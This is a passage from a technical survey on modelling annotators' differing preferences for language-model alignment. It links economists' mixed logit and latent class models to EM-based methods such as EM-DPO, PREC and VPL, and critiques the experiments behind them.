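and the data determine the vectors $\lambda_k$ along with the tastes. Boxall and Adamowicz (1999), in *Understanding Heterogeneous Preferences in Random Utility Models*, applied this approach to visitors choosing among wilderness parks in central Canada. Their traits included demographic details and people's motives for taking a wilderness trip. A trait changes the odds of belonging to a class without settling the matter, so two people with identical traits can belong to different classes. Boxall and Adamowicz prefer this to a continuous distribution because it can help explain where differences in taste come from.

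### Estimating the distribution

The mixed logit integral generally has no exact formula, so researchers approximate it by simulation. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, describe the usual procedure, called maximum simulated likelihood. For each trial value of $\theta$, researchers draw many taste vectors from $f$, compute the probability of a person's whole sequence of choices under each vector, and average these probabilities. They repeat this for everyone, add up the logarithms of the averages, and search for the $\theta$ that maximizes the total.

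Hierarchical Bayes avoids the search. The researcher places a prior distribution on $\theta$ and runs an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It draws a taste vector for each person, given that person's choices and the current $\theta$, and then draws a new $\theta$, given everyone's taste vectors. After many rounds, the draws show both the likely values and their uncertainty. *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths* (Huber and Train, 2000) found that the classical and Bayesian methods gave almost the same estimates of individual tastes. But *Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models* (2017) points out that belief in this agreement rested mainly on that study's single dataset.

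Researchers can estimate latent class models with expectation-maximization (EM). The algorithm in Train (2008), *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, starts with equal mixing weights and a different taste vector for each class. The vectors must differ because identical classes would receive identical updates at every step. The algorithm then computes each person's responsibility for each class, which is the probability that the person belongs to it. It sets each mixing weight to the average responsibility for that class. It then fits an ordinary logit model for each class to everybody's choices, weighting each choice by that person's responsibility for the class. It repeats these steps until the estimates converge.

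### One person's taste

Once the population distribution is known, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of one person's taste:

$$h(w\mid y,\theta) = \frac{P(y\mid w)\, f(w\mid\theta)}{P(y\mid\theta)}.$$

Here $P(y\mid w)$ is the probability of the person's choices if their taste is $w$. In the earlier example, 30% of annotators were type B, who choose the short answer 88% of the time, while type A annotators choose it 12% of the time. An annotator who picks the short answer once has a 76% chance of being type B. If they pick the short answer again in a second comparison, the chance rises to 96%.

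When tastes vary continuously, Revelt and Train estimate a person's taste by drawing many taste vectors from the population distribution and averaging them, weighting each by the probability of the person's choices given that vector. In a simulation where tastes had a standard deviation of 1, using the population average as everyone's estimate gave a typical error of 0.8. One observed choice per person reduced the error to about 0.72, ten to about 0.45, and fifty to 0.25. These figures assume that the researcher knows the population distribution exactly.

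Revelt and Train then applied the method to 361 households that had each made 8 to 12 choices among four hypothetical electricity suppliers. The average customer disliked long contracts, with a coefficient of −0.21 per year, but one customer's estimate was +0.20 and another's was −0.40. To test such estimates, Revelt and Train held back each customer's last choice. The chosen supplier had an average predicted probability of 0.35 based on the population distribution alone. Adding the customer's earlier choices raised this to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 customers but got worse for the other 101, some of whom may have faced trade-offs in the last choice that had not come up in their earlier choices.

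### Two models of the same drivers

*A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Greene and Hensher, 2002) fitted both kinds of model to the choices of 274 drivers in New Zealand. Each driver made 16 choices among three hypothetical roads: a two-lane road, a four-lane road, and a four-lane road with a grass median. The roads also differed in travel time, tailgating and cost. The table shows how well each model fitted and how much drivers would pay to save an hour on the two-lane road. The third column converts the log-likelihood into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the chosen road, where random guessing would give 33%.

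| Model | Log-likelihood | Probability of chosen road | Value of an hour saved (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | −4,095.2 | 39% | 2.52 |
| Mixed logit | −3,594.6 | 44% | 7.36 on average |
| Latent class, three classes | −3,532.9 | 45% | 3.39, 7.33 and 1.26 |

Both models fit much better than plain logit, and the latent class model fits slightly better than the mixed logit. The comparison isn't a fair test of classes against continuous tastes, though, because the latent class model has 23 free parameters and the mixed logit has only 7. The mixed logit has no more parameters than plain logit because Greene and Hensher fixed the spread of each travel-time coefficient to match its average, so that no driver could prefer a longer journey.

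Yet the two models describe the drivers very differently. Weighting the three classes by their shares of drivers (32%, 27% and 41%) gives an average value of about NZ$3.60 for an hour on the two-lane road, half the mixed logit figure. If travel time on that road rose by 50%, its share would fall by 9 percentage points according to the mixed logit but by only 3 according to the latent class model. A model that fits past choices well may therefore still give an unreliable picture of people's tastes. Greene and Hensher did not declare either model better overall.

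The shape assumed for the distribution can also create tastes that probably don't exist. Train fitted both kinds of model to 508 Californians' choices between their own conventional car and alternative-fuel cars. With normally distributed tastes, the estimates imply that about 20% of people would rather pay a higher price, because a normal distribution with a large spread always extends past zero. They also imply that 42% would favour the conventional car if all the listed features were equal. A model with eight classes fitted slightly better, and in it only one class, with 25% of the population, clearly favoured the conventional car.

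### What economists ask of their data

These models depend on carefully collected choices. The studies above recorded about 8 to 16 choices per person, enough to separate lasting tastes from noise. Preference datasets for language models often have far fewer per person or are anonymous. Chidambaram and colleagues write that a single comparison from each of many users closely resembles real practice. Such data also lack a third option, and a theorem by Fox and co-authors shows that including one can make the distribution of tastes recoverable.

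Economists also design the choice sets. Greene and Hensher varied travel time, cost and other features according to a plan, and removed nearly all the choices in which one road was better in every respect. When a driver has to trade time against money, the choice shows how much each matters to them. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the typical practice for language models, in which developers sample two answers from the model. If the longer answer is usually also the more accurate one, annotators' choices show little about how much they value length.

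Many studies include an outside option, such as keeping one's present car or buying nothing, so that researchers can learn whether people want any of the new products as well as which they like best. Annotators usually have to pick one of two answers even if both are useless. A "neither" option with the same value on every prompt would give all rewards a common zero, which would fix the constant for each prompt that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined.

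Finally, a price gives utilities a common unit. If $w_q$ is a person's coefficient for some feature and $w_p$ is their coefficient for price, then

$$\text{willingness to pay} = -\frac{w_q}{w_p}$$

is the amount of money that one unit of the feature is worth to them. Someone who chooses more consistently has larger coefficients for both, but the ratio stays the same, so the noise in people's choices no longer affects the scale. Revelt and Train estimated that the average customer would pay 2.5 cents more per kilowatt-hour for their local electricity company than for an unknown one. They gave everyone the same price coefficient, partly because letting every coefficient vary can make the estimates unstable. But the assumption may be wrong. In Greene and Hensher's study the cost coefficient was more than three times as large in one class as in another.

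Money is an imperfect measure of how much people care, since a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. But annotators' comparisons usually involve no price or other common measure. Even if a developer recovered the full distribution of tastes from them, the rewards would still be measured relative to the noise in annotators' choices.

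## Discrete types fitted by expectation-maximization

The simplest way to apply latent classes to language models is to assume that annotators fall into a few types, each with its own reward function. Chidambaram and colleagues take this approach, though they concede that real tastes probably lie on a continuum. They defend discrete types as a standard approximation in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems that is easier to interpret and to learn from limited data. A developer can see what each type likes by looking at the answers its reward scores highly. Each reward is also fitted to the pooled data of everyone of that type, so if each person supplies 50 judgments, a type of ten people provides 500 instead of the 50 available from one person.

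Sorting users into a few types also means that only a few policies are needed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, present this as an advantage for robots that adapt to their users. In the United States, makers of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use must provide software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A company could hardly repeat this for every user's personal policy, but it might manage it for three or five policies. The drawback is that everyone of the same type gets the same policy, even though their tastes differ somewhat.

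### The two steps of EM

Developers start without knowing the annotators' types or each type's reward, but they could estimate either from the other. EM therefore alternates between inferring each annotator's likely type from the current rewards and fitting each type's reward to its members' choices.

Write $P_{ik}$ for the probability of all of annotator $i$'s choices under the reward of type $k$:

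$$P_{ik} = \prod_{j} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij},y^l_{ij})\big).$$

The log-likelihood of the mixture is then $\sum_i \log \sum_k \eta_k P_{ik}$, where $\eta_k$ is the mixing weight of type $k$. The sum inside the logarithm ties the types together, so developers cannot fit one reward without the others. EM gets around this with a lower bound. For any probabilities $q_{ik}$ that sum to one over the types,

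$$\log \sum_k \eta_k P_{ik} \;\ge\; \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{\eta_k P_{ik}}{q_{ik}}.$$

The two sides are equal when $q_{ik}$ is the responsibility

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k P_{ik}}{\sum_{l} \eta_l P_{il}},$$

which follows from Bayes' rule. The E-step computes these responsibilities from the current rewards and mixing weights. The M-step holds the responsibilities fixed and raises the right-hand side. There the logarithm applies to each type separately, so the problem splits into easy parts. With $N$ annotators, the new mixing weight is the average responsibility, $\eta_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}$, and the new reward for type $k$ minimises

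$$-\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^w_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij},y^l_{ij})\big).$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, except that each annotator's comparisons count in proportion to that person's responsibility.

The bound equals the log-likelihood after each E-step, and the M-step never lowers the bound, so the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. *Users as Annotators* (2025) credits Wu (1983) with proving that, under mild conditions, EM also converges to a stationary point, where the likelihood is locally flat but may not be at its highest.

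### Responsibilities in the running example

In the running example, 70% of annotators are type A, with a gap of 2 in favour of the detailed answer, and 30% are type B, with a gap of 2 against it. Each pick of a short answer is therefore $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely from a type B annotator as from a type A annotator, and each pick of a detailed answer is 7.4 times less likely. If an annotator picks the short answer $s$ times and the detailed answer $d$ times, then

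$$\log\frac{\gamma_B}{\gamma_A} = \log\frac{0.3}{0.7} + 2(s-d).$$

This gives the earlier type B responsibilities of 0.76 after one short pick and 0.96 after two. An annotator who picks the short answer in three of four comparisons also has a responsibility of 0.96, because the detailed pick cancels one of the short ones. An even split leaves the responsibility at its starting value of 0.30.

A model can't add up a person's picks this way when the data are anonymous. The mixture that Shen and colleagues fit can't do so either, because it assigns a component to each comparison separately.

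### The weighted refit

In the M-step, the annotator who picked the short response in three of four comparisons counts 96% toward type B's reward and 4% toward type A's. In this example every pair has the same gap for a given type, so the new gap is simply the log-odds of the weighted win rate, and the M-step needs no optimization. The table shows EM on a very large group of annotators who make four comparisons each. EM starts from a poor guess of two equally common types with slight, opposite preferences. A positive gap means that the type prefers detail.

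| Round | Type B's share | Type A's gap | Type B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.64 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.15 | −1.28 |
| 3 | 34% | 2.18 | −1.59 |
| 5 | 31% | 2.08 | −1.84 |
| True values | 30% | 2.00 | −2.00 |

At the start, an annotator who picked the short response in three of four comparisons has a responsibility of only 0.73 for type B, and the choices of many type A annotators also affect type B's reward. As the rewards move apart, the responsibilities move closer to 0 or 1, which moves the rewards further apart.

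For a fixed list of items, such as players or films, the M-step has a simple iterative solution. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes a version from Gormley and Murphy (2008). For pairs, with $s_k(a) = e^{r_k(a)}$ as the strength of item $a$ for type $k$, the update is

$$s_k(a) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{n:\,a \text{ wins}} \gamma_{nk}}{\sum_{n:\,a \text{ appears}} \gamma_{nk}\,\big/\,\big(s_k(a)+s_k(b_n)\big)},$$

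where $b_n$ is the opponent in comparison $n$ and $\gamma_{nk}$ is the responsibility attached to that comparison. The update stops changing anything once each item's weighted number of wins equals the number that the model predicts. Language models have no fixed list of answers, so developers train a network on the weighted loss by gradient descent instead.

### Hard assignment

Some methods assign each person entirely to one type instead of using fractions. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al.) assigns each annotator to the reward with the highest $P_{ik}$, without using mixing weights. It then refits each reward on the comparisons made by its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

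Park, Liu and colleagues, in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), state the goal of such a procedure directly. They look for the $K$ rewards that maximise

$$\sum_i \max_k \log P_{ik},$$

so that each person counts only toward the reward that explains their choices best. Their rewards share a network that turns a prompt and answer into a short list of features, and each type has its own weights on those features.

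Hard assignment gives biased estimates when people make few choices. In the running example, about 7% of annotators split their four picks evenly. If these annotators all start in type B, the procedure stops with 35% in type B and gaps of 2.34 and −1.60. If they all start in type A, it stops with 28% in type B and gaps of 1.93 and −2.31. Refitting and reassigning leave either grouping unchanged, so the result depends on the starting point, and neither result matches the true values even with unlimited annotators. Soft assignment avoids this by counting each evenly split annotator partly toward both types. With dozens of informative choices per person, nearly all responsibilities are close to 0 or 1, and the two methods give almost the same estimates.

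Park and colleagues also bound how far their policies fall short of what each person would want. As the number of types increases, one part of the bound grows because learning more rewards takes more data, and another part shrinks because the people within each type are more alike. The first part falls as each person makes more comparisons, but adding more people does not reduce it to zero. The proof therefore doesn't show that having many people can make up for having few choices from each, which is the main practical attraction of types. The method may still do better in practice, since this is only an upper bound.

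### EM-DPO: policies in place of rewards

Chidambaram and colleagues combine soft assignment with DPO. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, treats $\beta \log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as the reward of type $k$, and works as follows:

1. Make $K$ copies of the reference policy, one for each type, and set all mixing weights to $1/K$.
2. Compute the probability of each annotator's choices under each policy, and from these the responsibilities $\gamma_{ik}$.
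3. Set each mixing weight to the average responsibility for that type.
4. Train each policy $\pi_k$ to minimise the weighted DPO loss
$$-\sum_i \gamma_{ik}\sum_j \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y^w_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y^l_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_{ij}\mid x_{ij})}\right).$$
5. Return to step 2. The experiments used five rounds.

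Expectation-maximization produces $K$ policies and a set of responsibilities for each annotator. A second algorithm uses these to build one policy with limited regret for every type. The same steps work when annotators choose among three or more answers, and these choices can reveal types that pairwise comparisons do not.

The published pseudocode leaves out $\beta$, although the derivation includes it. If developers trained the policies with $\beta = 0.1$ but dropped it from step 2, every implied reward gap would be ten times too large and the responsibilities would be far too close to 0 or 1.

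If the types started out identical, they would receive identical updates, as with Train's latent classes, so they have to start out different. Chidambaram and colleagues assign the annotators to initial groups using K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around $K$ centres.

### Leaky updates for small types

Hard assignment can fail when a type has few members. Suppose that, early in training, a certain reward fits only two of 30 people best. The next M-step trains that reward only on those two people's judgments. A neural network can easily memorise so little data, errors included, and then predict everyone else's choices poorly. In the next E-step nobody new joins the type, and the two members may leave it too. The type has then collapsed, and the developer has one fewer than intended.

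Kim and colleagues designed a method called PREC to prevent this. It keeps the hard assignment but lets every person count a little toward every type. If $\hat z_i$ is the type assigned to person $i$, the weight of that person's data in the reward of type $k$ is

$$\omega_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat z_i = k,\\ \nu & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the leak $\nu$ is 0.05 in their experiments. If everyone labels 50 items, the type with two members has 100 labels of its own, and the other 28 people add the equivalent of 70 more. A type with ten members has 500 labels of its own and gains only 50. The leak therefore steadies small types and barely changes large ones. Setting $\nu$ to zero gives ordinary hard assignment.

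Scaled to sum to one, the leaky weights are also a valid choice of $q_{ik}$ in the earlier lower bound. Kim and colleagues prove that each round never lowers this bound, as long as the mixing weights stay fixed. Unlike in standard EM, the bound generally stays below the log-likelihood, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the likelihood itself rises. The leak is also the same for everyone, so someone whose choices fit two types equally well still counts twenty times as much toward one as toward the other.

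PREC learns from simpler data than the other methods. Users label single clips of a robot's movement as good or bad, and PREC models the probability of a "good" label as $\sigma$ of the clip's average predicted reward. The method also applies to comparisons if the difference between two clips' rewards replaces this average, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

Tests on four simulated walking robots compared the leak with hard assignment. When the shared network had first learned to predict the robot's movements, the leak raised users' average satisfaction with their policies by between 1% and 7%. Without this pretraining, it helped on two robots and hurt on the other two, so its benefit seems to depend on good features.

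### Tests with known types

Researchers can check an inferred grouping directly only if they know the true one, which normally means simulating the annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 users, split evenly into two groups. In one dataset, one group wanted answers for elementary school students and the other for PhD students, as in the single-reward test described earlier. Hard assignment had put every user in the right group by the fourth round. They report similar results for two other pairs of instructions, one contrasting concise with very informative answers and the other contrasting friendly with unfriendly answers.

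This shows that the procedure works on an easy test. Everyone in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction, so members of a group differed only because of randomness in GPT-4's choices. The two instructions were near opposites. The groups were also the same size, and the number of groups was known in advance.

People are easier to sort into groups when the groups' preferences differ strongly. Suppose two equal groups have opposite reward gaps of 2, as in the running example, and the rewards are already known. By a rough calculation, nine comparisons per person would put about 99.8% of people in the right group, and would sort all 60 people correctly nearly nine times out of ten. If the gaps were only 0.5, the same nine comparisons would put 78% of people in the right group.

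Kim and colleagues set a harder task, with 30 simulated users who differed in how much weight they gave to three qualities of a robot's movement, such as stability and energy efficiency. Each user labelled 50 clips. The researchers scored the groups by how compact and well separated they were in the users' true weights, with 1 as a perfect score. PREC scored 0.64 with two groups and 0.54 with five. A rival method that estimated each user's weights separately and then clustered the estimates scored 0.62 with two groups but only 0.27 with five, even though it had direct access to the three true qualities and PREC did not.

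The rival method probably did worse because 50 noisy labels are too few to estimate one person's weights well, and its clustering step cannot correct errors in those estimates. EM regroups people as its reward estimates improve. But in *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025), grouping users first and then fitting one Bradley-Terry model per group compared favourably with EM for a fixed set of options. Which method works better may depend on how informative each person's own data are.

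Clustering users first can also separate them by differences other than their preferences. As a baseline for EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues grouped users by the average content of the answers they chose. That average depends partly on which prompts each user received, so two users with the same taste could end up in different groups because one saw more questions about cooking.

Tests on real people have no known true grouping to compare with. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, learned a vector for each of 21 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and used the vectors to divide the workers into two groups. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, and the two groups' own models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the experiment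 gives little evidence about whether the groups were real.

The similarities between workers are no more convincing. When Shashidhar and colleagues represented each worker with eight numbers, the most similar pair they highlighted had a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical direction. But 21 workers form 210 pairs, and if the numbers were random, about one pair would be at least that similar. With 16 numbers per worker, they highlighted different pairs, and the similarities were much weaker.

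### Poor solutions and better starts

EM can also settle on a bad answer even when the model and data are good. If both types in the running example start with the same gap, every responsibility equals the mixing weight, and after one round both types have a gap of 0.63, the same as the single reward model. EM then stays there because this is a saddle point, where the likelihood is flat but would rise if the two rewards moved apart. If EM starts close to this point, it usually escapes, but slowly. With a large model and only five rounds of EM, the result may look the same as it would for a population without types.

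Other poor solutions are harder to notice. With three or more types, one reward may cover two real types while two others split a third type, and small changes to any of the rewards may not raise the likelihood. The usual remedy is to run EM from several random starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood. This takes little compute for a latent class logit model but a lot for a language model, where each start means training $K$ networks over several rounds.

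Researchers therefore put more effort into finding one good start. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* describes a method from Nguyen and Zhang (2023) for mixtures over a fixed list of items. The method clusters the rankings with a spectral method, which looks for the main directions of variation in the data, and then estimates each cluster's item strengths by least squares before EM begins. For EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest starting from annotators' demographics or from a language model's guesses about which annotators are alike. A demographic start would make the final types harder to interpret, though, because if they matched demographic groups, that might be partly because EM stayed close to its starting point.

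Even the best fit can mistake carelessness for taste. Suppose that everyone prefers detailed answers equally strongly, but half of the annotators choose carefully and half are in a hurry. The careful half behave as if the reward gap were 2 and the hurried half as if it were 0.5. A mixture with two types fits these gaps well, and a developer might then train two policies for people who want the same thing. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, address this problem for sequences of movements, where it also arises. Their mixture has $K$ rewards and $H$ noise levels, and every reward can occur with every noise level. For comparisons, the equivalent choice probability would be

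$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)}{\tau_h}\right),$$

where $\tau_h$ is the temperature, or noisiness, of group $h$. Zhu and colleagues applied the model to 140 yearly migration tracks from 79 white storks. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured four rewards and three noise levels over mixtures in which all birds were equally noisy. In preference data, a developer could run a simple check for the same problem by asking whether two types rank answers in the same order and differ only in the size of their gaps.

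### Paying for several models

Training a separate policy for each type takes a lot of memory and computation. Chidambaram and colleagues report that the memory for EM-DPO grows in proportion to the number of types, and the computation at least as fast, since more types may also need more rounds. Their model has about 7 billion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter each copy takes about 14 gigabytes and four types take 56, before counting the extra memory that training needs. One run of DPO took about 15 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. If each of four types needs its own run in each of five rounds, training takes about five hours. That is manageable for a research model, but memory and training time multiply in the same way for much larger models.

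The types can share most of their parameters instead. In PREC, all types use one frozen network, and each has its own small reward network on top. For language models, developers can freeze the base model and train a small adapter, a set of added weights, for each type. An adapter with 1% as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 0.14 gigabytes. Chidambaram and colleagues note that EM-DPO permits such sharing, but the M-step then no longer splits into separate problems, so developers must train all the types together.

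Sharing too many layers between types can remove the differences the types are supposed to capture. Park and colleagues tested this with two types on the five most active workers in the Reddit summary data, using 5,373 training comparisons from each worker. The rewards predicted choices less well when they froze the whole language model and trained only a final linear layer than when they froze the first 70% of the layers and trained the rest. The frozen features came from a model trained to write summaries, and may not have represented what these workers disagreed about.

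## Continuous tastes inferred from a few choices

A mixture poorly represents someone whose taste falls between its types. Suppose a user in the running example likes detailed answers only slightly, with a reward gap of 0.5, and so picks them 62% of the time. After 100 comparisons, a mixture with gaps of 2 and −2 will almost certainly assign this user to type A and predict that they pick detail 88% of the time. More comparisons only strengthen the wrong assignment. A developer could add types, but the number needed grows quickly when people differ in several ways at once. If people can care a little, somewhat or a lot about each of ten qualities, there are 59,049 combinations. A latent vector of ten numbers can represent all of these combinations and the tastes between them.

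Many models of this kind treat a user's reward as a weighted sum of shared features, with the user's weights as the latent vector. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves that efficient learning then requires users varied enough that their weights together cover every direction in feature space that could change which answer is best. For example, if no user in the training data cares about humour, a model cannot learn from their choices which answers are funny.

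Developers would also like to infer a new user's tastes from a handful of comparisons without retraining anything. This is easy with discrete types, because Bayes' rule gives the responsibilities from the $K$ trained rewards. For a latent vector, Bayes' rule requires an integral, which Revelt and Train approximated by simulation, separately for each customer. An EM procedure would have to approximate such an integral for every person in every round of training, and again for each new user. Amortized inference avoids this by training one network to map a person's choices to an estimate of their latent vector. Training the network takes a lot of compute, but estimating a new user's vector then takes only a single pass through it.

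### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPL, the best-known method of this kind. VPL trains an encoder to estimate the latent vector and a decoder to compute rewards from it.

In the version for language models, a pretrained model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. The encoder receives several comparisons by one person, called the context, and that person's choices. It processes each comparison with a small network and combines the results with a self-attention layer, which can handle any number of comparisons. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each entry of the latent vector $z$. These describe a Gaussian distribution $q(z)$, which should be wide when the choices give little information about the person.

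VPL then draws a latent vector

$$z = \mu + s \odot \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Writing the draw this way lets gradient descent adjust $\mu$ and $s$. The decoder takes $z$ and the numbers for a new prompt and answer, and outputs a reward $r(x,y,z)$. The Bradley-Terry model then turns these rewards into choice probabilities.

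VPL needs to know which choices came from the same person, but nothing else about that person.

Poddar and colleagues tested the language version on simulated users. In their UltraFeedback-P data, each user judges answers by one of GPT-4's scores, such as helpfulness or honesty. The encoder clustered users who shared a criterion, and VPL predicted choices better than a single reward model. It still did better when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in the context, and longer contexts made it more robust. With half the labels flipped, the context carried no information and VPL did only as well as a single reward model. These tests show that an encoder can infer a taste from a few choices, but not that continuous vectors describe people better than types do, since the simulated users belonged to two or four types.

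### The evidence lower bound

Let $P_i(z)$ be the probability of annotator $i$'s choices if their latent vector is $z$. VPL also needs a prior $p(z)$, the distribution of latent vectors before anyone has made a choice, which is normally a standard Gaussian. The likelihood of the choices is $\int P_i(z)\,p(z)\,dz$, as in a mixed logit model with a neural network for the reward. Instead of simulating this integral, VPL maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

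$$\log \int P_i(z)\,p(z)\,dz \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_i}\big[\log P_i(z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_i \,\|\, p\big).$$

This evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the bound that EM uses, except that a continuous vector replaces the type and the prior replaces the mixing weights.

The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the choices when it receives latent vectors drawn from the encoder's Gaussian. It rises when the encoder passes on useful information about the person. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the prior. For a standard Gaussian prior it equals

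$$\mathrm{KL}(q_i\|p) = \tfrac12 \sum_j \big(\mu_{ij}^2 + s_{ij}^2 - 1 - \log s_{ij}^2\big),$$

so it grows when the encoder places someone far from the centre or with great confidence. A few ambiguous choices don't justify a large penalty, and the estimate should then stay close to the prior. The penalty also keeps latent vectors in the region that the prior covers, which matters later because VPL trains its policies on vectors drawn from the prior.

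The bound falls short of the true log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the exact posterior. EM removes this gap at every E-step, but VPL can only make it small on average because it uses the same encoder for every user. *VISTA* (2026), which adapts VPL to survey answers, reduces the gap but is somewhat slower. It starts from the encoder's mean and improves it with 100 gradient steps on the user's own answers, with a penalty that keeps the result close to the starting point.

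In practice, researchers multiply the KL term by a weight. Poddar and colleagues raised and lowered this weight between 0 and 1 in their control experiments, but set it to zero for UltraFeedback-P. With a weight of zero, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood, and no term in it keeps the standard deviations from shrinking toward zero. The latent vectors in that experiment may still be useful, but their standard deviations don't reliably show how uncertain the model should be.

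### Putting users' rewards on one scale

Once VPL has a reward for every latent vector, developers can train one policy that takes $z$ as an input and adapts to each user. Poddar and colleagues did this in simulated control tasks, where people compare states of the environment instead of answers. In one task, users wanted a robot to reach different places in a maze, and each preferred the state with the shorter path to their goal.

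The learned rewards had very different scales for different latent vectors. A policy trained on all of them would mostly serve the users whose rewards had the largest scale. This is the scale problem described earlier, and it arises here because the maze users follow a fixed rule and so choose without noise.

The solution was to replace each reward with an average win probability. In the notation for answers,

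$$\tilde r(x,y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)\big],$$

where $y'$ ranges over other answers in the data. (The experiments used 1,000 comparison states.) The new reward lies between 0 and 1 for every user. A gap of 10 over some alternative becomes a win probability of 0.99995, and a gap of 2 becomes 0.88, so the two users now count about equally. In the maze, policies trained on these rewards succeeded more often than policies trained on the raw ones. They also beat two simpler fixes. Dividing rewards by their average for each latent vector failed badly, and dividing them all by the largest reward worked less well in the maze, though about equally well in a task with a robot arm.

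This scaled reward is the Borda count from the discussion of pooled fitting, computed for one latent vector instead of the whole population, and it has the same drawbacks.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

A comparison that everyone answers the same way reveals nothing about a new user's taste. Poddar and colleagues therefore look for the set of comparisons whose answers would carry the most information about the latent vector $z$. They draw many candidate sets of two to eight comparisons and run the encoder on every possible combination of answers to each set, so a set of two takes 4 runs and a set of eight takes 256. A set scores highly if different answers would lead to clearly different estimates of $z$.

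The search happens once, after training, and every new user then answers the same questions. In the control tasks, policies performed as well with chosen comparisons as with twice as many random ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Poddar and colleagues report a larger reduction, with about two chosen comparisons matching eight random ones.

The calculation treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. This could overrate a question that 99% of people answer the same way, because it gives the rare answer too much weight. The questions also don't adapt to the user's earlier answers. Poddar and colleagues did not test the method on language models, though they suggest it could transfer.

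### When the reward ignores the latent vector

Models like VPL can fail through posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same Gaussian for every annotator and the decoder learns to ignore $z$. The model then uses the same reward function for everyone.

The ELBO can lead to this. Suppose the model predicts only one choice per training example, and each example incurs the full KL penalty. By the bound above, the objective cannot exceed the logarithm of the population's choice probability. In the running example, a single reward matches that probability exactly, so it reaches the maximum without using a latent vector.

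With more choices per person, the predictive gain from a latent vector can exceed its KL penalty. Knowing a user's type in the running example raises the average log-probability of each choice by 0.28. A latent vector that fully reveals the type incurs an average KL penalty of at least 0.61, so at least three choices must share one latent vector before the total gain exceeds the penalty. If the two types agreed on 90% of all pairs and the decoder already predicted those pairs well, the average gain would fall to 0.028 and the number of choices needed would rise to 22. Sparse data and a strong decoder are therefore a bad combination, because the decoder reads both answers in full and can learn everything that users agree on from the text alone, which leaves little for the latent vector to add.

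Shrinking the weight on the KL term is not enough to prevent collapse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found collapse in VPL even with a weight of 0.0000003. They suggest that noisy choices and complex texts make the encoder unstable, and that the decoder then learns to ignore its output, $z$. This collapse can be hard to reverse because the encoder learns from the choices only through the decoder's use of $z$. Once the decoder ignores $z$, the encoder receives almost no signal to improve.

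Kim and Kim's data may also have made collapse more likely. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which their two types of user agreed, and a single reward then scored about 50%. A single reward scored 62% on Kim and Kim's two-type data, which suggests that both types preferred the same answer in many pairs.

### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, SPL, starts from an experiment. They swapped the winner and loser in every comparison in a user's context, then gave the result to the encoder as if it came from a person with exactly opposite tastes. The swap changed nothing when VPL had collapsed, but when VPL worked, it reversed the sign of the mean $\mu$ and left the standard deviations the same.

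SPL trains the encoder to behave in this way. With $\ell = \log s^2$, it adds the loss

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\eta$ is 0.1. The first part is zero when the two means point in opposite directions, and the second when the log-variances point in the same direction. An encoder that gives the same output before and after the swap can't make the first part zero.

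SPL also changes how the model uses the encoder's output. A Gaussian has a single peak, so SPL passes each sample from it through two transformations that can give the distribution a more complicated shape. Each one shifts and rescales the latent vector. The shift depends on the part of the encoder's output that reverses when the two responses are swapped, and the scale depends on the part that doesn't. The decoder then uses the latent vector to rescale and shift the numbers that represent the text, whereas VPL appends the vector to them.

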